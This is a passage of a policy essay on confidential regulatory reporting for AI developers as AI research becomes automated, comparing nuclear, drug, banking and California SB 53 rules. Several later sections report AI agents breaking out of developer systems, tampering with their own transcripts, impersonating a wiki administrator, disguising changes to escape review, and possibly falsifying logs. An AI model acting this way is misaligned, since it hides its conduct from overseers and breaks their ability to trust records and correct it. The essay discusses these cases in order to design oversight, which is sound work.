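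A rise this fast is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of research work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, doubling about once a month on average.

The table applies each set of rules as if it covered AI developers and treats human review as a safety control.

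| Rules | What the developer would owe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Principle 11 | Notice of what looks like a significant failure of controls | No fixed number of days, but promptly |
| Nuclear event rules | A telephone call if the change significantly degraded safety, then a written report | Within eight hours; in writing by May 21 |
| Nuclear defect rules | A report if the approval tool could create a substantial safety hazard | As late as May 30; in writing by June 27 |
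| Investigational new drug application | An amendment if the company chose to relax its review; otherwise nothing urgent | Before the change |
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps a mention in the next internal-use summary | Up to three months later, or on another schedule the developer has set |
| ARI's blueprint | A material-change filing, then the usual quarterly figures | By March 26; then after the quarter ends |

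Under Principle 11, a company would probably report quickly that people had stopped checking much of the code, because a reasonable regulator would want to know.

The nuclear event rules would require much faster reporting if they applied, but the developer could argue that they don't. A plant need not report a failed pump if another was ready to do the same job, and the developer could say its automated tests were a similar backup. That argument would be weak if the same AI model had written both the code and the tests, because one flaw could then make both fail.

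Drug rules are designed for changes that a company plans, so they handle gradual drift badly. SB 53 would require an urgent report only if the developer found something worse than drift. For example, if it discovered on March 22 that agents had disguised their changes to escape review, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it by April 6.

ARI's deadline suits the case best because ARI had automated research in mind. But an increase from 0.5% to 1% is also a doubling, and few regulators would want an urgent filing about a change that small.

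Setting a minimum level of review would settle most of these disputes. If the developer had promised that people would review at least 75% of AI-written training code, a steady rise in unreviewed code would have broken that promise in about a week, on a date that an examiner could check. Reactor licences contain such limits. AI developers could put them in their safety frameworks, and the time allowed for reporting could run from the date of a breach.

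### Measuring danger and choosing a trigger

Some differences between AI and the older industries might defeat confidential reporting however well lawmakers wrote the rules. Others are constraints that a good law can accommodate.

AI has no agreed measure of danger. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of core damage, and a drug company agrees with the FDA in advance on what its trial will measure. Nobody can say with similar authority how dangerous it is to leave 40% of training code unreviewed. The US government has benchmarks for deciding which models its voluntary review covers, but *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* explains that they are classified (Coleman, 2026). Outside researchers therefore cannot tell whether the benchmarks are any good.

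Reports could help economists better estimate the "returns to research effort", or *r*, which describes whether AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. If *r* is above 1, better AI improves research fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and progress accelerates; if it is below 1, progress slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Better estimates require data that companies hold on how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

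The lack of a measure therefore limits reporting but is also a reason for it. Without a measure, any rule that would automatically approve or ban a model based on one score is probably unworkable for now.

AI research also has no clear triggering event comparable to the first human dose of a drug. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which avoids having to decide when an altered model has become a new one. *Certified Safe* proposes a definite trigger, the start of a large training run, but that would miss a later change in how a company uses the model, such as the one in the example.

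A reporting law that comb ​ines calendar dates, numerical limits and an open-ended duty to report would cover most cases. It should expressly let the regulator define terms such as "material change", because, according to the AI Now Institute, American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law since a Supreme Court decision in 2024.

### What makes a false report risky

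A drug company that lies to the FDA may lose the right to sell its product. AI developers usually have no licence that a regulator could revoke, and the AI Now Institute argues that fines are often a routine expense for big technology companies. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small enough to be one.

Wills would prohibit companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision, which is close to a licence. ARI instead proposes emergency orders that would let senior officials immediately halt development, internal deployment or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such an order could stop a dangerous project, but it would do little about a company that understates its figures every quarter.

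Because AI developers don't need a licence, reporting would fail if it were copied from banking, nuclear power and drugs without the consequences that regulators in those industries can impose. Reporting could still work for AI, because a legislature can create a licence or raise the fines.

There may also be little physical evidence to expose a false report from an AI developer. Workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole in the steel, but a developer may be able to alter or delete the only record of what its models did. Banking suggests that regulators can manage without physical evidence, since bank examiners work almost entirely from records, and emails held by another bank exposed the false account of Jes Staley's friendship with Epstein.

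AI agents that get out of a developer's systems leave traces elsewhere, which unreviewed training code would not do. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Although the edits were on someone else's website, OpenAI seems to have known about them many months before the public did.

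A confidential reporting system for AI would be demanding to design. The regulator would need rules on keeping records, the right to inspect them and private conversations with staff. *Certified Safe* also recommends research on tracking computing power. Large training runs use a lot of electricity and hardware, so officials could compare a developer's account with its suppliers' records.

### Speed and the small number of developers

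The automation of AI research could make quarterly reports obsolete. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed within the estimated range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Each quarter would then contain roughly two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Reporting is easier to speed up than officials' responses. Large banks already send some data daily, and software could send a regulator the share of code that is unreviewed just as often. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that they never delivered. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare their responses in advance, and ARI would require each developer's safety framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment.

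At the current speed of AI development, the design of a confidential reporting system has to account for this. If development accelerated extremely and officials still had to debate each response from the beginning, the system would fail.

There are so few developers that even an industry average could reveal one company's figures, which makes it hard for a regulator to publish anonymous statistics. Publishing broad ranges after a year or so would reduce the problem but make the figures less useful. This constrains the design of a reporting system, but it would mainly limit what the public learns, since officials would still see each company's numbers.

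### Expertise and theft

Many of the people best able to judge a report on automated research are employed by the companies that would file it. Governments have recruited specialists before. Among the agencies that Anderson-Samways and colleagues scored, the Federal Reserve was in the 99th percentile for the share of staff with doctorates, and the NRC was in the 88th. Wills thinks public service and decision-making authority can partly compensate for lower pay, and ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers.

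A regulator can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that industry fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work in 2022. The agency has to account to companies for how it spends those fees. AI would add another problem, according to the institute, because a regulator would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose own AI products it might be examining.

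The shortage of expertise limits how a reporting system can be designed, and it may also be the most likely reason for one to disappoint, because a report that nobody understands is little better than no report. The boric acid reports at Davis-Besse are a good example.

Foreign intelligence services would also want the filings. In its September 8 update, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes similar worries about a US government clearinghouse for software flaws. Commentators feared that a single platform could become a target, and doubted that its operators could handle the number of reports AI would generate. The administration had scaled the project back by the time of the update.

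A regulator can limit the damage from theft by collecting less. It needs to know, for example, that 40% of the code went unreviewed, but it rarely needs the code itself and should almost never need a copy of the model. Examiners could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. A spy would probably still prefer to steal from the developer, which has all of the material. The reporting system therefore has to be designed with theft in mind, which is a reason to avoid long technical filings that officials might never read.

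### A government that is also a customer and an adversary

The US government buys AI for its armed forces and has already punished a developer in a dispute over its military use. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation and ruled that refusing military uses is protected speech, according to *A court affirms an AI lab's right to say no* (Linford, 2026).

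In a second case, a federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The second ruling is particularly awkward for confidential reporting. A good safety filing might well explain how a developer can change or restrict a model after deployment. If the Pentagon could read that filing, it might use the explanation as evidence against the developer, so a sensible lawyer would advise the developer to disclose as little as possible.

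Chan, Winter and colleagues warn of a related abuse, in which a government uses its powers over automated research to slow every company except one it favours. Reporting to state regulators does not fully avoid these conflicts, since California receives OpenAI's confidential reports and is also suing the company.

Lawmakers could give the reports to an agency that does not buy AI, forbid it to share them with procurement officials, and let companies sue over violations, although a company might never learn that someone had passed its filing on. Without such a barrier, the conflict of interest destroys the candour that secrecy is supposed to encourage. A barrier makes the conflict a problem that the reporting system can be designed to handle, though a more serious one than theft or the small number of firms.

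### Records written by AI

Older reporting rules were designed for records written by people. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. If AI agents also write the test summaries and activity logs, a developer may base its filing on documents that no employee has checked.

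Some agents have already tried to falsify such records. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Moody reports that agents on the German-language wiki created an account with the administrator's name, except that one letter was replaced with a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

False summaries written by AI agents create a legal problem as well as a technical one. Prosecutors in the Davis-Besse case had to prove what each person knew. If an AI agent wrote a false summary and an executive reasonably believed it, SB 53's exception for good-faith statements could excuse the company. The NRC's stricter accuracy rule would not excuse it. That rule would be the better model for AI because it gives the company a reason to check what its agents write. ARI would also require each developer to name an officer responsible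 for its safety framework.

For now, a reporting system can be designed around this problem. Staff can compare a sample of the agents' summaries with the underlying data, and separate software can keep logs that the agents cannot change. The system would fail if AI systems could falsify the logs and deceive the tools that check them, because an inspector could then read every record the company held and still not learn what its models had done.
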